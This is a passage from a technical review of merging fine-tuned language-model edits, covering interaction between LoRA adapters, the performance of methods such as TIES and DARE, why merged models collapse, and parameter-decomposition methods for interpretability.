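Training all the weights reduced the difference but did not remove it, so the low rank of LoRA adapters can't be the whole cause. The largest Qwen model showed the largest differences on code and instruction prompts, and even a small one on mathematics prompts. This is evidence against the idea that edits interact only because small models lack the capacity for both, although three model sizes from one family don't establish a trend.

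Two measurements on the 1.5-billion-parameter model help in judging these numbers. When Zhu and colleagues paired the code edit with a random weight change of the same length, the ratio was about 0.4%. So an edit's length alone produces little interaction, and the direction that training finds matters a great deal. Two code adapters trained from different seeds gave 9.3% on code prompts, slightly more than code+safety, although the researchers had expected two runs of the same task to add almost perfectly.

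The second reference value is harder to interpret. If two edits a and b are identical, the interaction term aᵀHb becomes aᵀHa, which is twice the edit's own second-order nonlinearity. Two runs of the same task produce different edits, but adding them moves the model further along any direction they share, so nonlinearity along that direction counts as interaction. Zhu and colleagues treat the value only as an upper reference point. The interaction can be larger on other prompts, as when a merge of safety and translation reached 38.7% on summarisation prompts.

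They also suggest that two edits interact more when their tasks are more closely related. Interaction is lowest with a random direction, higher for code+math, higher again for code+safety, and highest for two runs of one task. However, they have no independent measure showing that code is closer to safety than to mathematics, and similarity between the training data did not predict the ratios of new pairs.

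### Predictions for new pairs

A stronger test is to predict the interaction before training the adapters. Zhu and colleagues did this for two more tasks they planned to add, summarisation and translation. They predicted that each would interact strongly with the safety and instruction edits, moderately with the code edit, and weakly with the mathematics edit.

That gave four pairs predicted to have high ratios and two predicted to have low ones, which makes eight comparisons between a high pair and a low pair. All eight came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt. The high pairs had ratios between 9.4% and 16.6%, and the low pairs had 6.1% and 8.5%.

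The eight comparisons reuse the same few tasks, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent successes. The "high", "middle" and "low" labels can be assigned to the four original tasks in only twelve ways, and only the chosen assignment gets all eight comparisons right. That gives a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083, which is the lowest possible with this design.

The finer predictions were less accurate. Code with summarisation should have been in the middle but had a higher ratio than three of the four high pairs. The ordering was right in all eight comparisons on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but in only four on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts. Someone who knows the tasks can therefore roughly guess the average interaction, but the guess is no better than chance on mathematics prompts, where all the pairs had similar ratios.

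### The effect of the prompt's format

Zhu and colleagues then presented the same 60 public programming problems in three ways: as plain text, inside the Alpaca template (a standard wrapper that introduces an instruction and marks where the response should begin), and inside ChatML, Qwen's own chat format. The adapters were trained with the Alpaca template throughout and never with ChatML.

With plain text, the ratio for code+safety was 6.9 points higher than the ratio for code+math. In the Alpaca template, the difference fell to 0.3 points. The researchers predicted that ChatML would also reduce the difference, but there it was 12.5 points, with a wide interval of 7.7 to 20.9. So chat formatting by itself does not remove the difference. The drop seems specific to instruction templates like those used in training.

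The edits still interact inside the template, even though the ratio is much smaller there. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a companion study by the first author alone, Zhu (2026) measured the interaction and the merged model's movement from the base separately. The template increased the movement about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction stayed the same or grew by up to two and a half times. Training had taught the adapters to respond to this template, so they changed the next token a great deal there, and a similar amount of interaction became a tiny share of the total movement. If the interaction stays fixed, for example, a thirteenfold increase in movement turns a ratio of 8% into 0.6%.

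Zhu found the same pattern with two rewordings of the template. All three versions increased the movement from the base, by 11 to 35 times, and lowered the ratio in all 18 cases. A non-instruction prefix of similar length increased both the numerator and the denominator but had no consistent effect on the ratio.

The size of the effect varies by model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio was only about twice as high without the template as with it. The ratio also rose with the number of edits merged. At full strength inside the template, it was about 0.3% for two edits, 20% for four and 82% for six.

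A low ratio in the training template is therefore weak evidence that two edits are independent, which is why Zhu and colleagues recommend also testing merges on prompts without the template. The model's behaviour is equally real in both settings, and the ratio measures the interaction relative to everything else the edits do in that setting.

### Beyond the first token

All the ratios so far describe only the first token of the response, so they may overstate the interaction in longer text. When Zhu followed merged models for 48 tokens, the interaction was largest at the first token and then fell by a factor of 5 to 35. The movement from the base also fell, by a factor of 6 to 18, so the ratio need not fall as much.

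Zhu and colleagues made a similar check by feeding the models reference answers and measuring at every token. The difference between the two merges was 3.7 points on public code prompts, about half the first-token figure. On public mathematics prompts, where the first token had shown no clear difference, it was 1.9 points (interval 0.9 to 2.9). Measuring only the first token therefore partly explains why no clear difference had appeared on the mathematics prompts.

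Users care more about whether the code works. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of programming problems for which a model's first attempt passes all the tests. Zhu and colleagues computed the interaction term from the pass@1 scores of the four models and compared its size in the two merges. For code+safety, it was 4.1 points larger on the 164 problems of HumanEval+ (interval −2.4 to 12.6) and 0.1 points smaller on the 378 problems of MBPP+ (interval −2.7 to 2.4). The HumanEval+ result is too noisy to confirm or rule out a difference of the size seen in the ratios, while the MBPP+ result makes a large difference unlikely. Neither result establishes that interaction in next-token probabilities carries over to working code, and the ratio isn't enough to determine whether interaction makes merged models fail.

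All these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. With only three seeds, a simple sign test gives a p-value of 0.125 even when all three agree, so the narrow intervals above mostly reflect the variety of prompts and are weak evidence of how much new training runs would differ. "Safety" here is the name of a training set, and the study did not test whether the merged models refuse harmful requests.

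Because the ratio is computed from logits, two edits with a ratio of zero can still produce a surprising jump in the probability of a dangerous answer, as in the earlier example where the rate went from 0.1% to about 29%. The additive prediction is a sensible reference only for plain addition. TIES, a merging method that discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts between edits, shrinks the combined edit to between 40% and 70% of the plain sum. The additive prediction therefore overshoots, and the gap between it and the actual result no longer measures interaction between the original edits.

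### Can the weights alone predict interaction?

Comparing two task vectors takes much less computation than running four models and requires no prompts, but it can't show how the result changes with the prompts. A summary such as the angle between two vectors gives one number per pair, while the difference between code+safety and code+math ranged from 0.1 to 7.6 points in a single model as the prompts changed. At best, such a summary could predict an average over some set of prompts.

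Zhu and colleagues tested whether any of three measures predicted which new pairs of edits would interact most: the cosine similarity of the task vectors, the share of weights that the two edits push in opposite directions, and the overlap between the main directions of change in each layer. None did. The task vectors clustered weakly by task in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the researchers detected no clustering in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Yet the difference between the two merges on code prompts was just as large in the smaller model as in the larger one.

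In the companion study, cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.25 with measured interaction across nine pairs not used for calibration, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The size of the interaction inside the network's layers had a higher correlation, about 0.65, but measuring it requires running all four models, and with only nine pairs even this correlation was not statistically significant.

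Other researchers have tested the role of geometry by measuring the quality of merged models. This test is less direct, because edits can lower quality even when they add exactly. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for different subject areas of a factual quiz, then merged them either by ordinary averaging or by averaging the directions of the edits separately from their lengths. The second method should do better if overlapping directions cause the interference. The two methods did equally well on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the authors conclude that interference comes mainly from shared nonlinear processing inside the network.

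This experiment is weak evidence. The merged models answered only about 0.5% of questions correctly with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral, so there was hardly any performance for a better method to preserve. The two methods are also similar. For edits of equal length, they produce exactly the same direction whatever the angle between the edits, and differ only in the length of the result. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues explain the tie by saying that the adapters point in nearly the same direction, but the average cosine they report for Llama is 0.15, which corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees. They also didn't measure the nonlinear processing that they blame.

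Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested orthogonality more directly with image generators in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*. They merged adapters that had each learned one concept, such as a particular object. At each adapted layer, they randomly assigned every output coordinate to at most one adapter, which makes the adapters' contributions exactly orthogonal there. As a control, they randomly dropped the same proportion of coordinates but allowed overlap. Five viewers compared 1,740 pairs of images and preferred the orthogonal version to the control in only 52.7% of cases. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3%, apparently because dropping coordinates made the images worse. Orthogonality at one layer doesn't keep the concepts separate, because the next layer can mix all the coordinates again.

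Measurements that use data do better. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks and predicted the accuracy of all 190 pairwise merges from 28 measurements of each pair. They tested every prediction on pairs that included a task left out when fitting the predictor. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and model size.

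The most useful group of measurements compared the gradients of the two fine-tuned models on ten sample images per task. Removing that group lowered the average correlation by 0.15 from 0.54 for one version of CLIP, and by 0.13 from 0.65 for the other. Removing the angles, distances and lengths of the task vectors lowered it by only about 0.01. This fits the second-order expansion, in which the interaction aᵀHb depends on the curvature H, which can't be computed without inputs. However, the result concerns accuracy after merging, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure the interaction term.

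Researchers have reported conflicting results even on whether overlap between two edits helps or hurts a merge. Zhou and colleagues found that merges went better when the two edits responded to overlapping directions in their inputs. In the experiments with random weight changes described earlier, Ji and colleagues got slightly better merges by preferring pairs with less overlap. They note the conflict and suggest that the effect depends on how the edits are produced and selected. Overlap is a poor basis for declaring two edits safe to combine until someone can predict whether it will help or hurt.

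## Why do merged models degrade, and do merging methods fix the cause?

The overlap between two task vectors poorly predicts how they interact, yet several popular merging methods work by changing that overlap before adding the edits. These methods often produce useful models, but the ones that help may do so mainly by changing the weights less. In the merges that fail worst, removing the interaction does not restore the lost skills.

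### How merging methods combine edits

Plain averaging takes the mean of n fine-tuned models' weights. If the models share a base, the result is θ₀ + (1/n)(τ₁ + … + τₙ), so each edit τᵢ is scaled by 1/n. Task arithmetic replaces 1/n with a coefficient λ, which engineers usually choose by trying several values on validation data. Both methods adjust only the size of the edits, on the view that too much total change damages the model and too little leaves the new skills weak.

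TIES assumes that edits interfere by pushing the same weight in opposite directions. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (such as the top 10% or 20%) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then elects the sign with the larger total change across the edits. Finally, it averages the changes that have the elected sign and discards the others. Suppose three edits change a weight by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5, and all three survive trimming. Plain addition gives +0.4. TIES elects the positive sign, discards the −0.5 and averages the other two to get +0.45, which it then multiplies by λ.

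DARE assumes that most of the changes in a task vector are redundant and that dropping many of them leaves fewer collisions between edits. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a change of 0.6 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 6 otherwise, so its average is still 0.6. However, the expected squared length of the edit grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 a DARE edit is about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as the original.

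Spectral methods work on whole matrices. Task Singular Vectors, which Crisostomi helped develop, expresses each task's change to a weight matrix as a sum of pieces, σuvᵀ. Each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and writes to one direction u in its output, with strength σ. To merge T tasks, the method keeps the strongest 1/T of each task's pieces. It adjusts all the input directions as little as possible to make them perpendicular to each other, does the same for the output directions, and adds the pieces together. The method is based on the assumption that tasks interfere when they use overlapping directions within a matrix.

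None of these methods computes the interaction term, which depends on the model's inputs. The sign conflicts that TIES resolves aren't necessarily interactions, because opposing changes can cancel even when they add exactly. Edits at right angles can also interact, as in the earlier two-weight network w₁w₂.

All of them also assume that a given weight plays the same role in every model. Networks trained from different random starting points can have similar neurons in a different order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, but averaging the network with its swapped copy blends neurons that do different jobs. Crisostomi's thesis therefore includes an algorithm that matches the neurons of several networks before averaging them. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually don't need this step, but they can still merge badly. *MergeBench* (He,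 Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both descend from Llama-2.

### How well merged language models perform

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging whatever fine-tuned models are publicly available. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and twelve public fine-tuned checkpoints of each. For each base, they merged 15 random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 checkpoints, and also all twelve together. They measured average accuracy on 16 general benchmarks.

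The table shows how often the merged model beat its base, followed by the average change in accuracy in percentage points. Iso-C, another spectral method, gives every direction in the summed edit the same strength.

| Method | 2 checkpoints | 6 checkpoints | 12 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 100%, +0.74 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 87%, +0.18 | 75%, +0.13 |
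| Task Singular Vectors | 22%, −1.41 | 8%, −2.04 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 12%, −1.97 | 0%, −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of these methods, was the only one whose gains grew steadily. With twelve checkpoints it also beat the best single checkpoint for three of the four base models. The gains are small, but only a quarter of the individual checkpoints beat their base on these tests, so merging must have combined something useful from mostly worse models.

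The comparison between methods is less informative than it looks because the methods changed the weights by very different amounts. Hitit and colleagues ran TIES with only the largest 10% of changes and a coefficient of 0.1, so it barely altered the model and had little chance to help or hurt. The spectral methods moved the weights a distance of 100 to more than 300 from the base, while task arithmetic generally stayed below 50. Hitit and colleagues suspect that these large movements caused the losses. They also describe task arithmetic as effectively averaging the task vectors, although their printed formula adds them at full strength. If it did average them, it may have succeeded because it changed the weights less.

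The 16 benchmarks also don't measure refusal, even though each of the four pools included at least one checkpoint labelled "abliterated", meaning that its makers had removed its tendency to refuse requests. A merge could therefore score higher while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

Merging worked much better when the checkpoints had clear and separate roles. Hitit and colleagues also merged mathematics models with medical models, and the joint model did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's models alone.

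Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FusionEval*, tested whether merging preserves specialist skills. From each base model they trained five experts, one each for mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, on 180,000 to 334,000 examples per expert. They divided the merged model's score on each of eight benchmarks by the relevant expert's score. The table gives the average ratio over all eight benchmarks and the ratio for tool use alone.

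| Method | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-4B, tool use | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 66% | 51% | 78% | 51% |
| Task arithmetic | 91% | 47% | 96% | 47% |
| TIES | 82% | 45% | 94% | 52% |
| DARE | 89% | 46% | 94% | 47% |
| Joint training on mixed data | 74% | 97% | 77% | 93% |
| Distillation from the experts | 90% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

On average, task arithmetic did better than training one model on a mixture of the five datasets. On Qwen3-8B, it also beat the code expert on a set of programming problems, 56.6% to 47.3%. But the 4-billion-parameter merge kept only about 4% of what the tool-use training had added. It scored 31.1% on the tool-use benchmark, while the tool-use expert scored 66.0% and experts in other fields scored just under 30%. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the experts' outputs, preserved tool use but needs more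 data and computation.

These scores can't show whether the other edits destroyed the tool-use skill. Merging usually scales each edit down, and the tool-use edit might fail at reduced strength even by itself, which would be single-edit nonlinearity. Running that edit alone at the strength used in the merge would test for this.

### Combinations that fail under every method

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that how much a merged model degrades depends more on which tasks are merged than on the merging method. They fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters on eight short language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and merged all eight resulting models with each of five methods. With plain averaging, Qwen2.5-14B lost 2% of its accuracy on sentiment classification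 but 85% on WNLI, a pronoun task. Task arithmetic and TIES gave nearly the same results on both tasks.

They also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models' performance.

Some of this damage may affect the form of the model's answers more than its skill at the task. WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%, but the averaged model scored 12.7%. After a DARE merge, Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 0% on two other two-answer tasks. A model that had only forgotten a task would do better by guessing, so these models were probably either consistently choosing the wrong label or no longer producing valid labels.

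Cao and colleagues ran statistical tests and found that the task had an overwhelming effect, while the merging method had no significant effect (p = 0.575). But they did not compare the methods task by task, so the large differences between tasks could hide a difference between methods. DARE did much worse than the other methods on several models. With Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it lost 57% on average, while plain averaging lost 17%.

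### Removing the interaction from a merged model

In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu tested directly whether interaction causes merges to fail. A transformer carries a vector for each token, the hidden state, from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. Zhu ran each prompt through the base model, the two models with one edit each, and the merged model, then computed

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀

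at each layer, where h is the hidden state of the last prompt token. This is the interaction term applied to the inside of the network.

To find where the interaction comes from, Zhu gave the four versions of a layer the same interaction-free input, h_A + h_B − h₀. Any four-way difference in the outputs must then have originated in that layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 69% of the total interaction came from layers passing on and amplifying interaction they had received. Similar measurements on Llama-3.2-1B gave 65%.

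The first version of this measurement was mostly rounding error. Models usually run in the bfloat16 number format, which between 1 and 2 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.008. A true interaction of 0.001 calculated from four such numbers will show up as either zero or something far too large. When Zhu repeated the calculation with more precise numbers, 75–90% of the interaction apparently created within each layer turned out to be rounding error. The error was similar for all tasks, so it made the layers appear to create the same amount of interaction in every merge. Anyone subtracting the internal states of nearly identical models should check for rounding error.

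Zhu then removed the interaction at a chosen layer by replacing the merged model's hidden state h_AB with h_AB − I, which equals h_A + h_B − h₀, and letting the remaining layers run as usual. On code prompts, this lowered the output's interaction ratio by about 19% for a merge of code and safety edits, averaged over five layers. Changes of the same size in other directions mostly raised the ratio.

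The effect varied widely by layer, which the average does not show. Erasing the interaction at layer 3 or 8 had almost no effect, because later layers still contained both edits and rebuilt at least 99% of it. Erasing it at layer 25 of 28 removed 56% of the output interaction, but for code and mathematics, erasing it at that layer slightly increased the output interaction. Even when a hidden state is an exact sum, the logits may not be, because the layers after it are nonlinear.

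Less interaction did not make the two-task merges behave more like the experts. Zhu measured the probability the merged model assigned to text written by the relevant expert. Late erasure barely reduced the difference between merge and expert in two training runs, and increased it in the third.

### Collapsed merges without their interaction

Those merges had lost little performance, so Zhu looked for merges that failed badly. Adding six edits at strength 1.5 to Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered its code score from about 0.9 to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in the three training runs.

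Interaction between the edits was an obvious possible cause. With prompts in the training template and edits at strength 1, going from two tasks to six increased the absolute interaction 111-fold, while the model's total movement from the base stayed within 1%. Two edits form one pair and six form 15, and the measure grows roughly with the square of the interaction's size. We would therefore expect about 15-fold growth if the pairs' interactions pointed in unrelated directions, and about 225-fold if they were equal and all pointed the same way. Zhu's average ratios imply growth nearer 250-fold, so the exact factor is uncertain, but the interactions clearly reinforced each other.

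Yet erasing the interaction repaired none of the collapsed merges. When Zhu erased it at layer 25 of 28, the code score did not change in any of the three runs. That erasure affected only the last prompt token, so the interaction could have returned as the model wrote its answer. Zhu then repeated the experiment at every token and at up to three late layers at once. The scores were between 0.25 and 0.39, better than before in one run and worse in two.

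A second test applied three edits at strength 2 to Qwen2.5-7B and scored the model on standard mathematics and programming benchmarks. Erasure recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

These models failed even when their late hidden states were exact sums of what each edit did separately, so the separate changes were enough to cause the collapse. When effects add perfectly, the code edit still contributes, but the other five edits can push the hidden state to a value the model can't use.

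The interaction may still have been harmful. If a model would fail with or without it, removing it repairs nothing, even if the interaction alone would have been enough to cause the failure. Doubling the interaction destroyed the remaining code ability in one run of the smaller model. Erasing only a quarter of it at every token raised the code score in all three runs, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, although the merged models then assigned a lower probability to expert-written code. Zhu could not explain this result.

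### Why some methods still help

If conflict between edits is only part of the problem, methods designed to resolve that conflict may work for another reason. Zhu compared four methods on the collapsed merges. In the table, "trimming only" means the first step of TIES without sign election, and the distance column shows how far the merged model's hidden states are from the experts'. The 7-billion-parameter results come from the one training run that met Zhu's criterion for collapse.

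| Method | 1.5B: code score | 1.5B: interaction ratio | 1.5B: distance from experts | 7B: mathematics | 7B: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

On the smaller model, TIES preserved the most ability and had the highest interaction ratio, partly because each method had its own additive prediction. When Zhu used the same prediction for all four methods, their ratios were almost identical, so the ratio could not be used to distinguish good merges from bad ones. Ranking the methods by distance from the experts' hidden states gave the correct order in both models.

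Trimming alone accounted for 60% to 74% of TIES's improvement over task arithmetic. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the total change smaller, which the remaining steps of TIES also do. DARE's poor results fit this explanation, since its rescaling makes each edit longer. The effect of the coefficient fits too. In the 7-billion-parameter run, lowering it from 2 to 1 cut the average loss on programming from 30% to about 10%. The best evidence would come from comparing TIES with task arithmetic after reducing task arithmetic's coefficient until both methods move the weights equally far.

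Evaluations with tuned coefficients come close to this. He et al. tuned both methods on Llama and Gemma models and placed them in the same middle tier, with DARE generally lower. In Cai et al.'s results, task arithmetic kept more of the experts' performance than TIES on both Qwen models. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of a small model for multiple-choice decisions, also points to size. It reports that adding task vectors at full strength lowered scores by up to 7.7 points on unfamiliar kinds of questions, that averaging four models stayed within 2.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning, and that DARE did not repair the full sum.

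In *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026), TIES averaged 3 to 10 points higher than task arithmetic on all four language models tested. But on two of them, it scored 17 and 19 points lower on XSTest, a safety benchmark. Choosing a merging method by its average score can therefore make a model less safe even as its other skills improve.

### Does conflict between tasks predict failure?

Cao and colleagues looked for measurements that could predict a bad merge. They merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B models and compared the losses with several properties of each pair. Four measures of conflict between the weight changes, including opposite signs and the angle between task vectors, did not correlate significantly with the losses. But the distance between the two fine-tuned models' hidden states on the same inputs correlated significantly with the losses for every merging method except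 DARE.

The contrast is smaller than the p-values make it appear. With 28 pairs, the p-values for hidden-state distance (0.001 to 0.006) correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and the best weight measure's p-value of 0.085 corresponds to about 0.3. Still, the measure had some practical use. In one group of eight adapters where a task had lost 71%, replacing that task with a more compatible one reduced the group's worst loss to 18–19%.

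Cao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why hidden-state distance should matter. If two experts' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, any merging method must produce a state at least Δ/2 from one or both of them, which is a squared distance of at least Δ²/4. However, this argument applies only if the merged model has to match both experts on the same inputs. A merge can succeed by matching the mathematics expert on mathematics and the code expert on code, and then the bound is of little use for predicting its performance.

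The best predictor in Zhou and colleagues' study was the difference between the fine-tuned models' gradients, and they interpret their results as evidence of interference between tasks. This is compatible with Zhu's findings if interference means that one edit pushes the model away from what another task needs, which can happen even when the edits don't interact. Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment that fits an explanation based on the size of the edits. Penalising large gradients during fine-tuning, which keeps models closer to the base, improved accuracy after merging by 0.41 points.

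Researchers disagree about whether a merge fails because of one edit or because of the combination. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats mergeability as a property of the individual edit, measured by how much of its knowledge remains after merging with various others. Zhou and colleagues object that mergeability also depends on the other edits and the merging method. In their image models, the properties that best predicted success under averaging and DARE differed from those under task arithmetic and TIES. The results for WNLI suggest that some edits merge poorly under almost any method, but an edit that merged well several times could still fail when combined with a new one.

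### From small models to larger ones

Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the effect of size within that range is unclear. Merging worked better on stronger base models in the experiments by He and colleagues. Task arithmetic also kept more of the experts' average performance on Qwen3-8B than on Qwen3-4B, but it did equally badly at tool use on both. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the loss from plain averaging rose with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 14% at 3 billion parameters to 17% at 7 billion and 19% at 14 billion, though the variation between tasks was larger than these differences.

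The evidence about what causes collapse is narrower still. Zhu also measured how interaction travels through the network in a Llama model, but erased the interaction from collapsed merges only in two sizes of Qwen2.5, with rank-16 adapters and three training runs each. Those merges used strengths of 1.5 and 2, which are higher than most engineers would choose. Losses at ordinary strengths, such as the missing tool use in the Qwen3 merges, could have a different cause. Erasing the interaction from one of the Qwen3 merges would test this.

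## Can a network's weights be split into parts that sum to the whole?

A merged model has known parts, because engineers trained each edit separately. Most networks come from a single training run, and nobody knows in advance what their parts are or whether they have any. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that search for such parts. It relies on version (d) of the additivity assumption, which is that the parts sum to the weights and that any combination of parts an input doesn't need can be removed.

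A reader of the Alignment Forum post *Attribution based parameter decomposition* pointed out the idea's connection to task arithmetic. One of the developers had not known the relevant paper, but said that other signs of linearity in weight space had influenced the project.

### Parts as large as the network

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) introduced the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). In APD, each part is a vector with as many coordinates as the network has parameters, because one mechanism can involve many neurons in several layers. The paper argues that if a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue, for example, a single vector in weight space implements it. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs that use the fact, and setting the vector to zero should not change the output on any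 other input.

APD trains the parts with three penalties. The first is the squared difference between their sum and θ. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output on a given input, runs the network with only the top k parts, and penalises any change in the output. The third pushes each part's matrices towards low rank, so that the part reads and writes only a few directions. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, explains in an interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, that without the third penalty the whole network could count as a single part, which would explain nothing even though it sums to the weights and is the only part needed for each input.

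APD recovered the intended parts in three toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. It is impractical for much larger models because splitting a network into 1,000 parts takes 1,000 times the network's memory. The user also has to choose k without knowing how many parts are needed for an input. Gradients often predict poorly how removing a part would affect the network.

### Rank-one parts and random masks

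In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a cheaper method, known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Like the pieces in Task Singular Vectors, part c reads one direction of the input, V_c, and writes one direction of the output, U_c. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, such a part needs 3,840 numbers, while an APD part needs about 2.4 million for that matrix alone. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. A mechanism that needs several directions or layers is split into several rank-one parts, which researchers group together afterwards.

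SPD also replaces the gradient estimates. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each part's causal importance on each input, a number g_c between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies every part by a mask,

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and absent. The masked matrix is W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, and the reconstruction loss is

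L = D( f(x | W), f(x | W′) ),

where D measures the difference between the original output and the masked one. A further penalty, Σ|g_c|^p, pushes the importances down. Together, the two terms reward SPD for declaring as many parts as possible unneeded, provided that the output survives whatever the masks do to them.

When a model processes text, the importance of a part of its weights also depends on which token in the sequence it is processing. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025), which extends SPD to transformers, gives the example of the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model processes "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first, although the same weights handle both.

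### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show that removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test. Their decomposition has a small part θ_x for every training input x, invented to produce the right output on x and counted as the only part needed for x. A leftover part is added so that all the parts sum to the network's weights. This decomposition passes the test perfectly, but it is a lookup table and has nothing to do with how the network works. It fails if the masks are allowed to switch the other parts back on, because parts invented for other inputs then interfere with the output on x.

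The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. If the parts in S₁ explain the output on x₁ and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂, a network containing both sets must still give roughly the right output on both inputs. In principle, one could build an account of the whole model from explanations of single prompts.

A network can pass this test even if its parts' effects do not add. When all the needed parts are in place, the output must stay constant whatever happens to the rest, so the unneeded parts have no effects or interactions. But the needed parts can interact however strongly. For example, the two-weight network w₁w₂ splits into one part containing w₁ and another containing w₂, and every nonzero input needs both weights, which are multiplied together. Version (d) is therefore closer to weight disentanglement, with a separate list of relevant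 parts for every input, than to functional additivity.

Random masks can also miss bad combinations. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each change some logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards, so that together they cancel. Independent random masks typically leave a net change of about 0.09, but keeping all the upward parts and removing all the downward ones changes the logit by 5. Random sampling will almost never produce that combination.

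The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for damaging masks. At each training step it adjusts the numbers r_c by gradient ascent to maximize the reconstruction loss, then trains the parts to withstand the resulting masks. It also keeps the random masks. Any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its rank-one parts goes into a leftover matrix, which is treated as unneeded on every input and so must also be removable. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without the adversarial search, an adversary could make the masked model predict worse than random guessing.

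### The dispute over weight linearity

Better training helps only if the network has suitable parts to find. Some interpretability researchers doubt that ordinary networks do, and a small example shows why. Take a layer whose matrix has 5s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere,

M = [[5, 0], [0, 5]],

so that it multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5. Suppose the network uses those two dimensions to represent three features, in directions 120 degrees apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The natural split has one part for each feature, 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, which multiplies that feature by 5. But these three parts sum to a matrix with 7.5s on the diagonal.

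The excess comes from the angles between the features. When the input is v₁, the parts for v₂ and v₃ also respond, and together add another 2.5v₁. The parts can't sum to the matrix while each multiplies its own feature by 5, because correcting the sum means shrinking all three by a third, and each part by itself then multiplies its feature by only 3.33.

Supporters of parameter decomposition answer that M shouldn't be split by feature. They argue that the layer treats every feature identically, so it contains one mechanism, and a good method should report it as one. The skeptic who proposed the example agrees. The example shows that a network can have more features than parts, which is a problem only if each feature is expected to have its own part.

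Thresholds raise a harder objection. If on some input part A adds 0.8 to s and part B adds 0.6, the unit described earlier, which outputs max(0, s − 1), gives 0.4. Removing B lowers the output to 0, because A alone does not bring s above 1. The input therefore needs B as well as A, even if B belongs to an unrelated mechanism. If most neurons serve many mechanisms at once, as researchers generally expect, almost every input might need almost every part. The early toy models are weak evidence against this, because in the clearest successes each weight served a single mechanism, so different mechanisms did not share a threshold.

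The reply comes from theoretical work on circuits in superposition. Researchers have designed networks that run more small circuits than they have neurons, by spreading each circuit over many neurons and using only a few circuits at a time. In these designs, the weights of the circuits do sum to the weights of the network. The circuits disturb each other, but the disturbances are mostly unrelated and stay small. Superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions, but a network still can't hold more independent circuits than it has weights.

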